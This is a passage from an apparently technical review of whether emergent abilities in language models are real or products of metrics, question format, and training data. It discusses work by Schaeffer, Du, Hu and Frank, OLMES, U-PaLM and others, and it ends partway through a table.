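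Schaeffer and colleagues expected exact match to rise steeply and claim that a smooth change in p accounts for the steepness, so the objection about the axis only partly addresses their argument. But there are only four models, and the two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, so the results cannot show how smooth the curve is between those two. The survey also notes that the formulas were compared with the data only by eye, with no error bounds or statistical test.

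### A multiple-choice model with no floor at 50%

For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues replace the power p^L with a step function, the usual all-or-nothing way to score an item. In their mathematical model, the probability p depends only on the language model's size, so it is the same for every item.

If the two options share all the probability, the correct option is chosen whenever p exceeds 0.5, and every item switches from wrong to right at the same model size. In the invented family above, this happens at about 1.8 billion parameters, where the loss falls below 0.69. All smaller models would score 0% and all larger ones 100%. The vertical axis of the paper's illustration therefore runs from 0 to 1, while that of the published example beside it runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

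This jump starts from 0%, not from chance. A guessing model can score 50% only if the probabilities differ between items. Letting them differ gives the margin model again, and accuracy in that model doesn't start out flat either.

Accuracy could stay at chance if both options became more probable together. If each option's share of the whole vocabulary rises from 0.03 to 0.45, the loss on the correct answer falls from 3.5 to 0.8 while accuracy stays at 50%. Accuracy rises only once the correct option becomes more probable than the other. The step function does not explain why this would happen at one model size rather than another, so the cause of the jump remains open.

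### The metrics behind the BIG-Bench jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if a jump reflects a real change in ability, it should appear under every reasonable metric. To test this, they used a list of BIG-Bench jumps that Wei had labelled by hand. The jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, and more than 92% of the jumps appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

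The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks use those two metrics. If 90% of tasks used them, about 90% of the jumps would appear under them even if the metric had no effect.

The researchers also warn that some jumps are probably due to luck, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes around 88,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million.

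Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. One type of network compressed pictures and reconstructed them, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. When the researchers instead counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the success rate rose suddenly. A jump also appeared when another network had to classify several images in a row correctly to score at all. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in language models.

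### The Brier trap

The most direct test for multiple-choice questions used Google's LaMDA models, whose answers are available through BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped and rescored the answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

This result is less convincing than it looks, because the Brier score depends on confidence as well as knowledge. Take a guesser who picks one of two options without regard to the question and always gives it a probability of 90%. A correct guess scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and a wrong one 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, so the average is 0.82. A guesser who always gives both options 50% scores 0.5, which is much better, but knows just as little. In general, a guesser with confidence c averages

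Brier = c² + (1 − c)²

A real jump can disappear in this way. The table shows an invented model family in which the three smaller models are guessing:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Brier | Cross-entropy on the two options | Mean probability of the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 90% | 50% | 0.82 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Second | 80% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Third | 70% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
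| Largest | 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The Brier score and cross-entropy both improve at every step, and neither column shows a jump where accuracy rises by 30 points. The first two improvements come entirely from lower confidence.

The mean probability of the correct option avoids this problem, because on a balanced test it is 0.5 for any model that is guessing. Above chance, however, it rewards overconfidence. A model that is right on 60% of the items scores 0.52 if its confidence is always 60%, and 0.60 if its confidence is always 100%.

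A simple check is to compare the Brier score with 0.5, the score for giving each of two answers a probability of 50%. On a balanced two-choice test, a model that ignores the questions can average below 0.5 only by luck, so a clearly lower score is evidence of knowledge. But a model that knows some of the answers can still score above 0.5 if it is overconfident. One that is 60% accurate and 90% confident scores 0.66. The baseline is also lower if the answers are unbalanced. When 70% of the answers are yes, always giving "yes" a probability of 70% scores 0.42.

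Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to the LaMDA results in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The four tasks have two, two, four and five options. Some of the plotted scores seemed too low for the usual formula, so Du and colleagues inferred that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the scores by the number of options. Giving every option equal probability would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model beat those baselines.

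On this reading, much of the smooth improvement could come from the models becoming less overconfident, and the jump remains. The reading depends on an inference about how the scores were calculated, and it does not prove that the smaller models knew nothing. According to the survey, one of the tasks, matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump in accuracy.

### Cross-entropy on the tasks that jumped

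The improving cross-entropy that Wei and colleagues reported in their 2022 survey needs the same scrutiny. For the three of the six tasks in which the model chooses among options, they also plotted the average log probabilities of the correct and incorrect options separately. The two rose together as models grew and separated only at about the size where accuracy began to rise.

According to the survey, both averages rose because larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which removed very low values. This is the same effect as the Brier trap. In the invented family above, the average log probability of each option rises from −1.20 to −0.78 between the smallest and the third model, although all of these models are guessing. The improvement in cross-entropy on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that small models were learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. One of the three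 tasks also has only 32 items.

Du and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier study by Xia and colleagues. In that study, the perplexity of correct options fell smoothly on almost all the BIG-Bench tasks examined, but the perplexity of incorrect options fell too, and the two diverged only at the end of training.

In the other three tasks that Wei and colleagues studied, the model writes out its answer. Cross-entropy began improving at smaller model sizes than exact match did, but its trend also changed at the size where exact match jumped. Wei and colleagues also scored three written-answer tasks with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. Those scores jumped at the same model size as exact match.

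The partial-credit results are weaker evidence than they seem, because BLEU and ROUGE can themselves change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations. BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. The bend in cross-entropy is harder to dismiss, because it is large and breaks the earlier trend on the task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, as Wei notes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

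### Which score matters

Wei also argues that exact match is often what people want from a model. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

Wei would still value a smooth score that could be used to predict the hard one from smaller models. The cross-entropy analysis did not provide one, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that any other smooth score could. Barak argues similarly in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that researchers may be able to predict the exact loss of a model trained with N FLOP and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with N/10 FLOP cannot.

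A related complaint is that the smooth metrics were chosen after the jumps were known. On the LessWrong forum, one commenter on the mirage paper argued that jumps are interesting because they occur on natural metrics that people had picked in advance, and asked what edit distance had ever predicted. Another replied that partial credit is just as natural, and that teachers may avoid it mainly because it takes more work. The complaint is weaker for the Brier score, because a meteorologist introduced it in 1950 to grade weather forecasts.

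For two-choice questions, the better score depends on how people will use the answers. If they see only a yes or no, accuracy matters most. If they also see the model's confidence and can ignore uncertain answers, the Brier score is useful. A model that lowers its confidence from 90% to 50% on questions it cannot answer is safer to rely on, even though it still cannot answer them. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open which metric is best and say they know of no studies on whether human judgment has thresholds of its own.

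### Scores plotted against pretraining loss

Du and colleagues trained their own models to see whether flat stretches persist under continuous scores. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested saved versions about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same type of architecture, the same English and Chinese training texts, and the same way of splitting text into tokens, so their losses are comparable.

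On each of 12 tests, models with the same pretraining loss had about the same score, whatever their size. The tests fell into two groups:

| Pattern | Tests |
|---|---|
| Improvement from the start | WinoGrande and seven others on reading, general knowledge and common sense |
| Chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improvement | MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), GSM8K (math word problems) and a Chinese version of GSM8K |

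The 28 smaller runs stayed close to chance on the second group, as expected from models that had not reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the mean probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both measures showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5, so a model family could halve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions.

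The mean probability is the most informative of the three scores here, because a model cannot raise it just by becoming less overconfident when the correct answers are spread evenly over the options. The MMLU test was also long enough to detect a small lead over chance. With 14,042 questions, the standard error at 25% accuracy is about 0.4 points, so even a lead of one or two points should have been visible.

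These results led Du and colleagues to define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They write performance, rescaled so that guessing gives 0, as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η the threshold and f a function that rises as the loss falls. If the amount of training data is fixed and L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α, the threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in size:

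N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here N₀ is the model size at which the loss is 1 above its floor, L∞. If the threshold is 0.5 above the floor and α is 0.3, a model needs about ten times N₀ parameters before it scores above chance.

MMLU scores climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2, so the curve bends there but doesn't necessarily jump. The researchers had saved versions 43 billion tokens apart, which let them follow the climb in much more detail than a family with three or four sizes would. If one model in such a family had a loss just above 2.2 and the next size up had a loss far below it, scores could still show a large rise between the two.

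The loss of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training texts and on how a tokenizer splits them. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues matches a loss of 2.2 to about 2.7 billion parameters, yet GPT-3 models with around 10 billion still scored at about chance on MMLU. Loss may not determine the score even among comparable models. The survey describes work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities on later tasks.

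It is uncertain why some tests have a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that the reason is difficulty. RACE, a reading test, has a format similar to MMLU's but includes the passage needed for each answer, and its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues did not vary difficulty within a test to check this explanation.

In the experiment, accuracy on WinoGrande, which has two-choice questions, showed no flat start. It rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, with a correlation of −0.988, compared with −0.903 on MMLU. A two-choice format and all-or-nothing scoring are therefore not enough to produce a flat stretch.

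### What each side has established

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that exact-match scoring can make steady progress look like a jump from 0%, and that this accounts for much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. They have not shown the same for jumps from 50%, because their multiple-choice model starts from the wrong level and the LaMDA comparison does not separate knowledge from confidence.

Schaeffer and colleagues stated their conclusion with varying strength. In a figure caption in the preprint, they say that the researcher's metrics create emergent abilities. In the published version, they say only that the choice of metric can explain them, and add that large language models may still have emergent abilities. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer goes further and says the mirage "only exists because of the programmers'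 choice of metric".

Du and colleagues have shown that results on a large test can still have a flat stretch at chance level when answers are scored continuously. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes their work as shifting the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how it compares with a baseline. Du and colleagues' evidence comes from four-option tests and supports a threshold more strongly than a sudden rise after it.

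The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the curve. Stretching or compressing the scale can make almost any rise look gentle or abrupt, but it can't make a flat stretch rise, because two models with exactly the same accuracy will also get the same score on any measure calculated from accuracy alone. Only a score that uses more information, such as confidence, can reveal a change there, and that change may have nothing to do with the task.

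Other experiments have found abrupt changes under continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, small models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into successful and unsuccessful clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer. That score is continuous but depends only on the worst token, so the result does not fully answer an objection to nonlinear metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into web text. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies, even when measured by loss.

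The survey also reports that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests, using two sets of models (1,186 and 4,569) from a public leaderboard. This is weaker evidence against jumps than the number of models suggests, because a curve fitted to many model families will rise gradually if each family jumps at a different size. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

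Rescoring has not settled the dispute over PaLM's jump on Word-in-Context. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM at the time, and its accuracy of about 50% at both 8 and 62 billion parameters does not show whether the correct answers were becoming more probable relative to the wrong ones. Checking this would require PaLM's probabilities for both options on every item.

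## Do small models lack the ability, or fail at the form of the question?

Rescoring changes how researchers grade an answer, not the question. A model can have the ability being tested and still score 50% because it fails at the form of the question. Developmental psychologists face the same problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look at an object when they hear its name, well before they can say it, so a test that requires speech would not measure what they understand.

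Psychologists use the term task demands for whatever a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Putting a sum in a story adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, because the test-taker must also understand the story. Using larger numbers makes the test harder but adds no task demand, because working with them is still arithmetic.

On a two-choice test, a task demand can turn a small improvement into a jump, just as overlooked negation can. In this invented model family, each model copes with the form of the question on some of the items and guesses on the rest:

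| Model | Accuracy without the demand | Items on which it copes with the form | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 75% | 5% | 51% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 53% |
| Large | 85% | 80% | 78% |

Between the medium and the large model, the ability improves by 5 points and the score by 25.

### Hu and Frank's comparison

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands hurt small models more than large ones. They used 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from five families: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. For each of four abilities, they compared a low-demand method with a high-demand one.

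For the two reasoning abilities, the model either had to write the correct answer or only had to give it a higher probability than the other answers on a list. For the two language abilities, the researchers either directly measured the probability the model gave a word or sentence, or asked the model a question about it. Linguists call an answer to such a question a metalinguistic judgment.

| Ability | Low demands | High demands | Is the gap smaller in larger models? |
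|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Choose from a list | Write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Choose from a list | Write the answer | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Probability of the word after the passage | Probability of the word after a question about what comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Ask which sentence is more correct | Yes (p = 0.046) |

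Hu and Frank measured most of these gaps as differences in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 80% is as large as one from 80% to 94%, so a gap does not shrink merely because both scores approach 100%. For word prediction, they compared log probabilities instead.

The results for the two reasoning tasks are harder to interpret than the p-values suggest, because the two methods have different chance levels. In one problem with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. A model with no understanding of the problem will prefer $1.50 to $3 about half the time but will almost never write $1.50 without being given the options, so it would show a very large gap without any hidden ability. For the smallest Pythia model, the gap on these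 problems was infinite, which happens when one of the two accuracies is 0 or 100%.

A multiple-choice format can also make a small model look better than it is. On the problems with a tempting wrong answer, the small models gave slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but they gave much more to unusual answers not on the list. The larger models strongly favored the tempting answer.

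Hu and Frank also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at ten stages of its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, it performed well earlier with the low-demand method than with the high-demand one. Because the model's size was constant, this suggests that handling the form of a question depends on training as well as on the number of parameters.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

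The grammar test avoids unequal chance levels because guessing yields 50% under both methods. Each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Hu and Frank took 650 pairs from BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs, and added others from an earlier dispute about grammar in language models.

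Under the low-demand method, a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Under the high-demand method, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked for the number of the more correct one. They presented each pair in both orders.

Comparing probabilities generally gave higher accuracy than asking the model. Across all 13 models, this advantage was smaller in larger models, but Pythia and OLMo did not follow the trend. Their accuracy when asked stayed close to 50% at every size, up to 12 billion parameters, and the gap between the two methods hardly changed. A strong preference for one of the two numbers could produce this result, because a model would tend to be right on items where that number is the correct answer and wrong on the others.

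The earlier dispute shows the same contrast within single models. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. It concluded that the models tended to answer "yes" and failed to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, while people were much more reliable.

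*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) replied by pairing every sentence with a newly written, matching counterpart and comparing the probabilities within each pair. The models now scored at or near 100% on every type of sentence except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People were also below chance on that type, at 47.1%.

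The researchers then gave four models the exact instruction the human participants had seen, which was to answer C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, stayed near chance, although they had done very well on the pairs. Each model's size and training were the same in both tests, so the difference between its two scores must come from the method.

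Part of the difference arises because comparing two sentences is easier than judging one. Under the standard theory of such judgments, an unbiased observer who is right about 69% of single sentences would be right about 76% of pairs. This effect is far too small to raise a model's score from chance to nearly 100%, unless a strong preference for one answer also lowers its score on single sentences.

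Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) again asked about single sentences when they tested larger models in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*. They put 40 of the harder sentences, half of them ungrammatical, to each model ten times. One ungrammatical example is "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did". ChatGPT-4 answered correctly 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for 80 people. It scored 93.5% on the grammatical sentences, which implies about 67% on the ungrammatical ones, where people did better.

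An overall score "above human level" can therefore partly reflect a tendency to say yes. ChatGPT-4 also changed its answer from one presentation of a sentence to the next more often than people did (12.5% against 9.6%). But when the researchers counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and people. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because Bard and ChatGPT-3.5, the two smaller models, did equally badly and all three differ in more than size. The newer models may also have seen the sentences, which were already online.

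### Why one probability is not enough

Critics of the minimal-pair method object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. They argue that if a model's probabilities reflect knowledge of grammar, a probability cutoff should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why such a cutoff should fail even for a model that knows the grammar. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on its grammar. In simplified form,

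ln P(sentence) ≈ ln P(message) + d × ln ε

where d is the number of grammatical errors and ε is the small probability of making a particular error. Suppose one message is 1,000 times as common as another, and ε is 1 in 100. The common message with an error is then still ten times as probable as the rare message without one. GPT-2 gives a real example: it assigned a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. In a minimal pair, the message is nearly the same on both sides and cancels out.

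Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion) on matched pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Both models got about 80% of the pairs right. The researchers then pooled all the sentences and tried five ways of turning probabilities into a grammaticality score. The best score ranked the grammatical sentence higher in at most 75% of randomly drawn pairs.

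The smaller of these two models scored 80% with less than an eighth of the parameters of the smallest Pythia model that scored about 50% when asked, so the Pythia models probably had some knowledge of grammar. The 80% score also shows that any rise from chance on such pairs must happen at very small sizes or early in training. *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, by Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), examined that early period in small Llama-type models and in Pythia. Many grammatical phenomena followed a smooth power-law curve during training, but some did not.

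The same reasoning applies to Word-in-Context, because its usual prompt is a question about language. PaLM's rise from chance could reflect a better ability to answer such questions rather than to tell the meanings of "bed" apart. A low-demand version could replace "bed" in "trash on the bed of the river" with "bottom" or "mattress" and compare the probabilities. If small models gave "bottom" a clearly higher probability, their 50% score on the usual test would not show that they confuse the two meanings.

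### Choosing a letter or scoring the full answer

In many tests, the answer format adds a task demand. In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B and so on, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. In full-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, such as "basalt" and "iron" for a question about the Earth's core.

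*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared the letter and full-text formats on 15 base models and ten tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance with full text. Strong models did much better with letters. The largest Llama 3 model scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full text, probably because a model that sees all the options can compare them.

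The standard uses whichever format gives a model the higher score. The table shows the results for six of the models, with "L" where letters won:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | PIQA (two options) | Winogrande (two options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 31.4% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| Pythia, 6.7 billion | 44.6% | 74.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 54.2% | 77.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 67.3% L | 80.2% | 74.9% |
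| Llama 3, 8 billion | 79.3% L | 81.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 93.7% L | 91.6% L | 84.1% |

Taking the better of the two formats' scores is fairer to small models, but it can put a bend in the curve where one format overtakes the other. Between the two Llama 3 models, the PIQA score rises by 10 points and the better-scoring format changes, so the rise is not due to the model alone. On Winogrande, the full-text format scored at least as high as the letter format for all 15 models.

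Published scores can mix the formats without notice. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has published ARC-Challenge scores of 60.2% using full text and 78.6% using letters, both with 25 examples in the prompt. A chart that used full-text scores for small models and letter scores for large ones would contain an artificial jump of about 18 points.

Gu and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU during training. Its score using the full text of the answers rose early and then levelled off. Its score using answer letters stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens, then rose and overtook the full-text score. Since researchers nearly always score MMLU with letters, the format may explain part of the flat stretch that Wei and colleagues and Du and colleagues found on that test, but probably not all of it, because scores on RACE, which has a similar format, improved from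 the start.

### Linking letters to answers

To answer with a letter, a model must find the right option and then produce the letter next to it. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolated it with questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colors.

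Every model tested could name the correct color without fail when no letters were involved, but some could not reliably pick the letter that matched it. To make sure a model couldn't score well just by favoring one position or letter, the researchers placed the correct color in each of the four positions and repeated the test with the labels 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned this skill abruptly. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100%, though some of these saved versions still did poorly on harder tests. The jump reflects a large, real change in the model's use of letters, not in its knowledge of colors.

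Wiegreffe and colleagues also located the skill inside the finished, instruction-tuned model. They ran the model on two versions of a question with different correct letters, copied the internal state at one layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Layer 24 of 32 was decisive, mainly because of a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Unusual labels such as Q/Z/R/X added a step, because the model first raised the probability of A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

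Symbol binding fits the earlier explanation of a missing skill, but here the skill is needed to handle the question format rather than the subject matter. Many unrelated tests share that format, so a model that acquires the skill should improve on several of them at once. If accuracy on history, physics and law questions jumps at the same model size, learning the format is a simpler explanation than gaining three separate abilities.

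### Implied meaning and the kind of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how well a model handles a question without changing the model's size. In *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can infer a yes or no from an indirect answer. For example, if someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the implied answer is no.

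Most of the models, including very large ones, scored close to chance. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did much better, though still clearly worse than people. Fine-tuning on instructions and answers written for individual requests worked better than fine-tuning on standard tests rephrased as instructions or on ordinary dialogue.

The results don't show whether the fine-tuning taught the models to treat the exchange as a yes-or-no question or improved their grasp of what people mean. A test that scored natural continuations of the dialogue, such as "so there are no prints" against "so there are prints", would help separate these explanations. In a related approach, researchers fine-tune small models on a task's format to forecast jumps.

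### Is following the question part of the ability?

A jump in accuracy on direct questions is a real gain for users, whatever its cause. If someone asks a chatbot whether a sentence is correct and its reply is no better than chance, it doesn't help them that the model's probabilities favor the correct sentence.

Dentella and colleagues also argue that if a model is supposed to have human-like language abilities, any task that suits people should in principle suit the model too. Nobody can directly measure sentence probabilities in a person's mind, so comparing people's judgments with models' probabilities applies two standards. They add that a probability is only a number, and that it is people who interpret a lower number as "ungrammatical".

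Hu and colleagues reply that a question about grammar also tests whether the model knows the word "grammatical". A model that never saw that word in training could have learned sentence structure just as well and still be unable to answer. This is a good reason not to infer missing knowledge from a failure to answer, but it does not show that the model can use its knowledge for anything other than predicting text.

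The right method depends on the claim. Accuracy on questions phrased as users would ask them is the right evidence for whether a model can replace a person at a task. But a small model's score of 50% on such questions is weak evidence that knowledge of grammar appears only above a certain size, because a low-demand test may show that knowledge in much smaller models. Researchers often cannot run that test on the largest commercial models because it requires access to the models' probabilities.

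### Limits on answer length

The form of a question can also hold back large models. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of them, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion.

Hakim suspected that the large models wrote too much and talked themselves into errors. Seven models therefore answered these problems again with a length limit, for example 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The four models classed as large, one of which has only 32 billion parameters, improved from 40.2% to 66.5%. The three small ones slipped from 84.4% to 81.3%. The small models still led overall, but on two of the tests the order reversed:

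| Test | Problems | Lead without a limit | Lead with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 13 | Small models, by 13.1 points | Large models, by 7.7 points |
| MMLU, science and math | 11 | Small models, by 27.3 points | Large models, by 15.9 points |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 34 | Small models, by 23.5 points | Small models, by 24.3 points |

The reversals rest on only 24 problems, which Hakim picked because large models did badly on them. Almost any new prompt changes some answers, and on problems picked for their failures, more answers will change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. So part of the improvement may be unrelated to length. Applying the same limit to a random sample of the 1,485 problems would show how large that part is.

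The limit made almost no difference on BoolQ, the only two-choice test of the five. Hakim suggests that writing more is useful there because the questions require a model to combine information from several sentences.

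## Is size the cause, or something that changes along with it?

A jump in accuracy between two models may not come from their difference in size. Developers have often also trained the larger model on more or better text, and they may have used a better training method. To attribute the jump to size, researchers need to compare models that differ only in size, and such comparisons are rare among the largest models.

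### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Wei and colleagues suggest two possible reasons PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. PaLM's training text was of higher quality, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and PaLM splits numbers into single digits. They could not test either explanation because training a model for every difference would have cost too much.

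The amount of training text may also be the cause. Training the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model took 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies nearly 800 billion training tokens. GPT-3 took about the same compute (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP), but it is a larger model and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The comparison with GPT-3 is therefore evidence against the number of parameters as the cause, but hardly against compute.

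Scores on three two-choice tests show the same problem. The table gives zero-shot results that Tay and colleagues collected:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | BoolQ | PIQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 62 billion | 3.0 × 10²³ | 84.8% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 83.7% | 81.8% | 74.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 81.8% | 81.8% | 70.1% |
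| PaLM | 540 billion | 25.3 × 10²³ | 88.0% | 82.3% | 81.1% |

Gopher has at least four times as many parameters as the two models above it, but trails them by 5 and 7 points on Winogrande. The smaller PaLM model used the least compute of the four but beat Chinchilla and Gopher on two of the tests. Within the PaLM family, the larger model scored higher on all three. Size and compute seem to help when models are otherwise built and trained the same way, but other differences between models can outweigh them. Phi-3's high score on BrainBench, which its testers attributed to good training data, is consistent with this.

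Sometimes a model needs both the right data and enough size. According to Wei and colleagues, only models with PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters succeeded on the Persian questions in BIG-Bench. They also describe research in which size and compute stayed constant and models began to learn a rule of syntax only once examples of it were frequent enough in the training text. A plot of accuracy against that frequency would show a jump with no change in size.

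### Retraining PaLM without making it larger

Tay and colleagues changed the training method but not the model size. They took finished PaLM models, which had been trained to predict each token from the tokens before it, and trained them a little longer on the same collection of text with a mixture of exercises. In half the exercises, the model continued a passage after reading its beginning in both directions. In the other half, it filled in gaps. Some of these exercises had gaps about three tokens long, and others had much longer gaps or more of them.

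For the largest model this took 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.16% more compute. The result, U-PaLM, did better than PaLM on 19 of the 21 tasks that the researchers had picked because PaLM either jumped or struggled on them. The table shows four of the two-choice tasks:

| Task | PaLM, 540 billion | U-PaLM, 540 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 69.1% | 86.1% | 17.0 points |
| Navigate | 55.3% | 67.0% | 11.7 points |
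| Hyperbaton | 54.2% | 59.9% | 5.7 points |
| Causal judgment | 65.3% | 68.4% | 3.1 points |

If each test had 200 items, the gain on snarks would be about four standard errors and the gain on navigate between two and three. The other two gains could be luck. The choice of tasks probably also exaggerates the benefit. On four ordinary common-sense tests, the average rose by only 1.2 points, and the 62-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on Winogrande.

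On the navigate task, U-PaLM with 8 billion parameters beat the original PaLM with 540 billion. The smaller model did better because it was trained differently, so PaLM's score of 55.3% did not mean that the task required a still larger model.

It is unclear which part of the method did this. Tay and colleagues changed the training objective and let the model read the prompt in both directions, so that it could interpret "turn right" using the steps that follow. GPT-3's developers had suspected both the training objective and the reading direction when their models failed on Word-in-Context. Separating the effects of the two changes would require testing a model with only one of them.

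### Pretraining loss in place of size

More parameters, more text and a better method can all lower a model's pretraining loss, so some researchers prefer to plot scores against loss. Du and colleagues did this when they found their loss threshold, but all of their models had the same training data.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined what happens when the data and other conditions change. They related a model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers of a test:

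L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses a model could reach with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted to the results. The researchers collected more than 6,000 saved versions of models and changed one condition at a time. If a condition matters, the versions trained under it fall on a new curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size, the length of text it could process at once or the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference. Even switching from Llama to Mamba, which lacks the attention mechanism most language models use, had little effect.

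Three Llama models from the study show how much the data matter. Each has 417 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens, but of different text collections:

| Training text | Loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on PIQA answers | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
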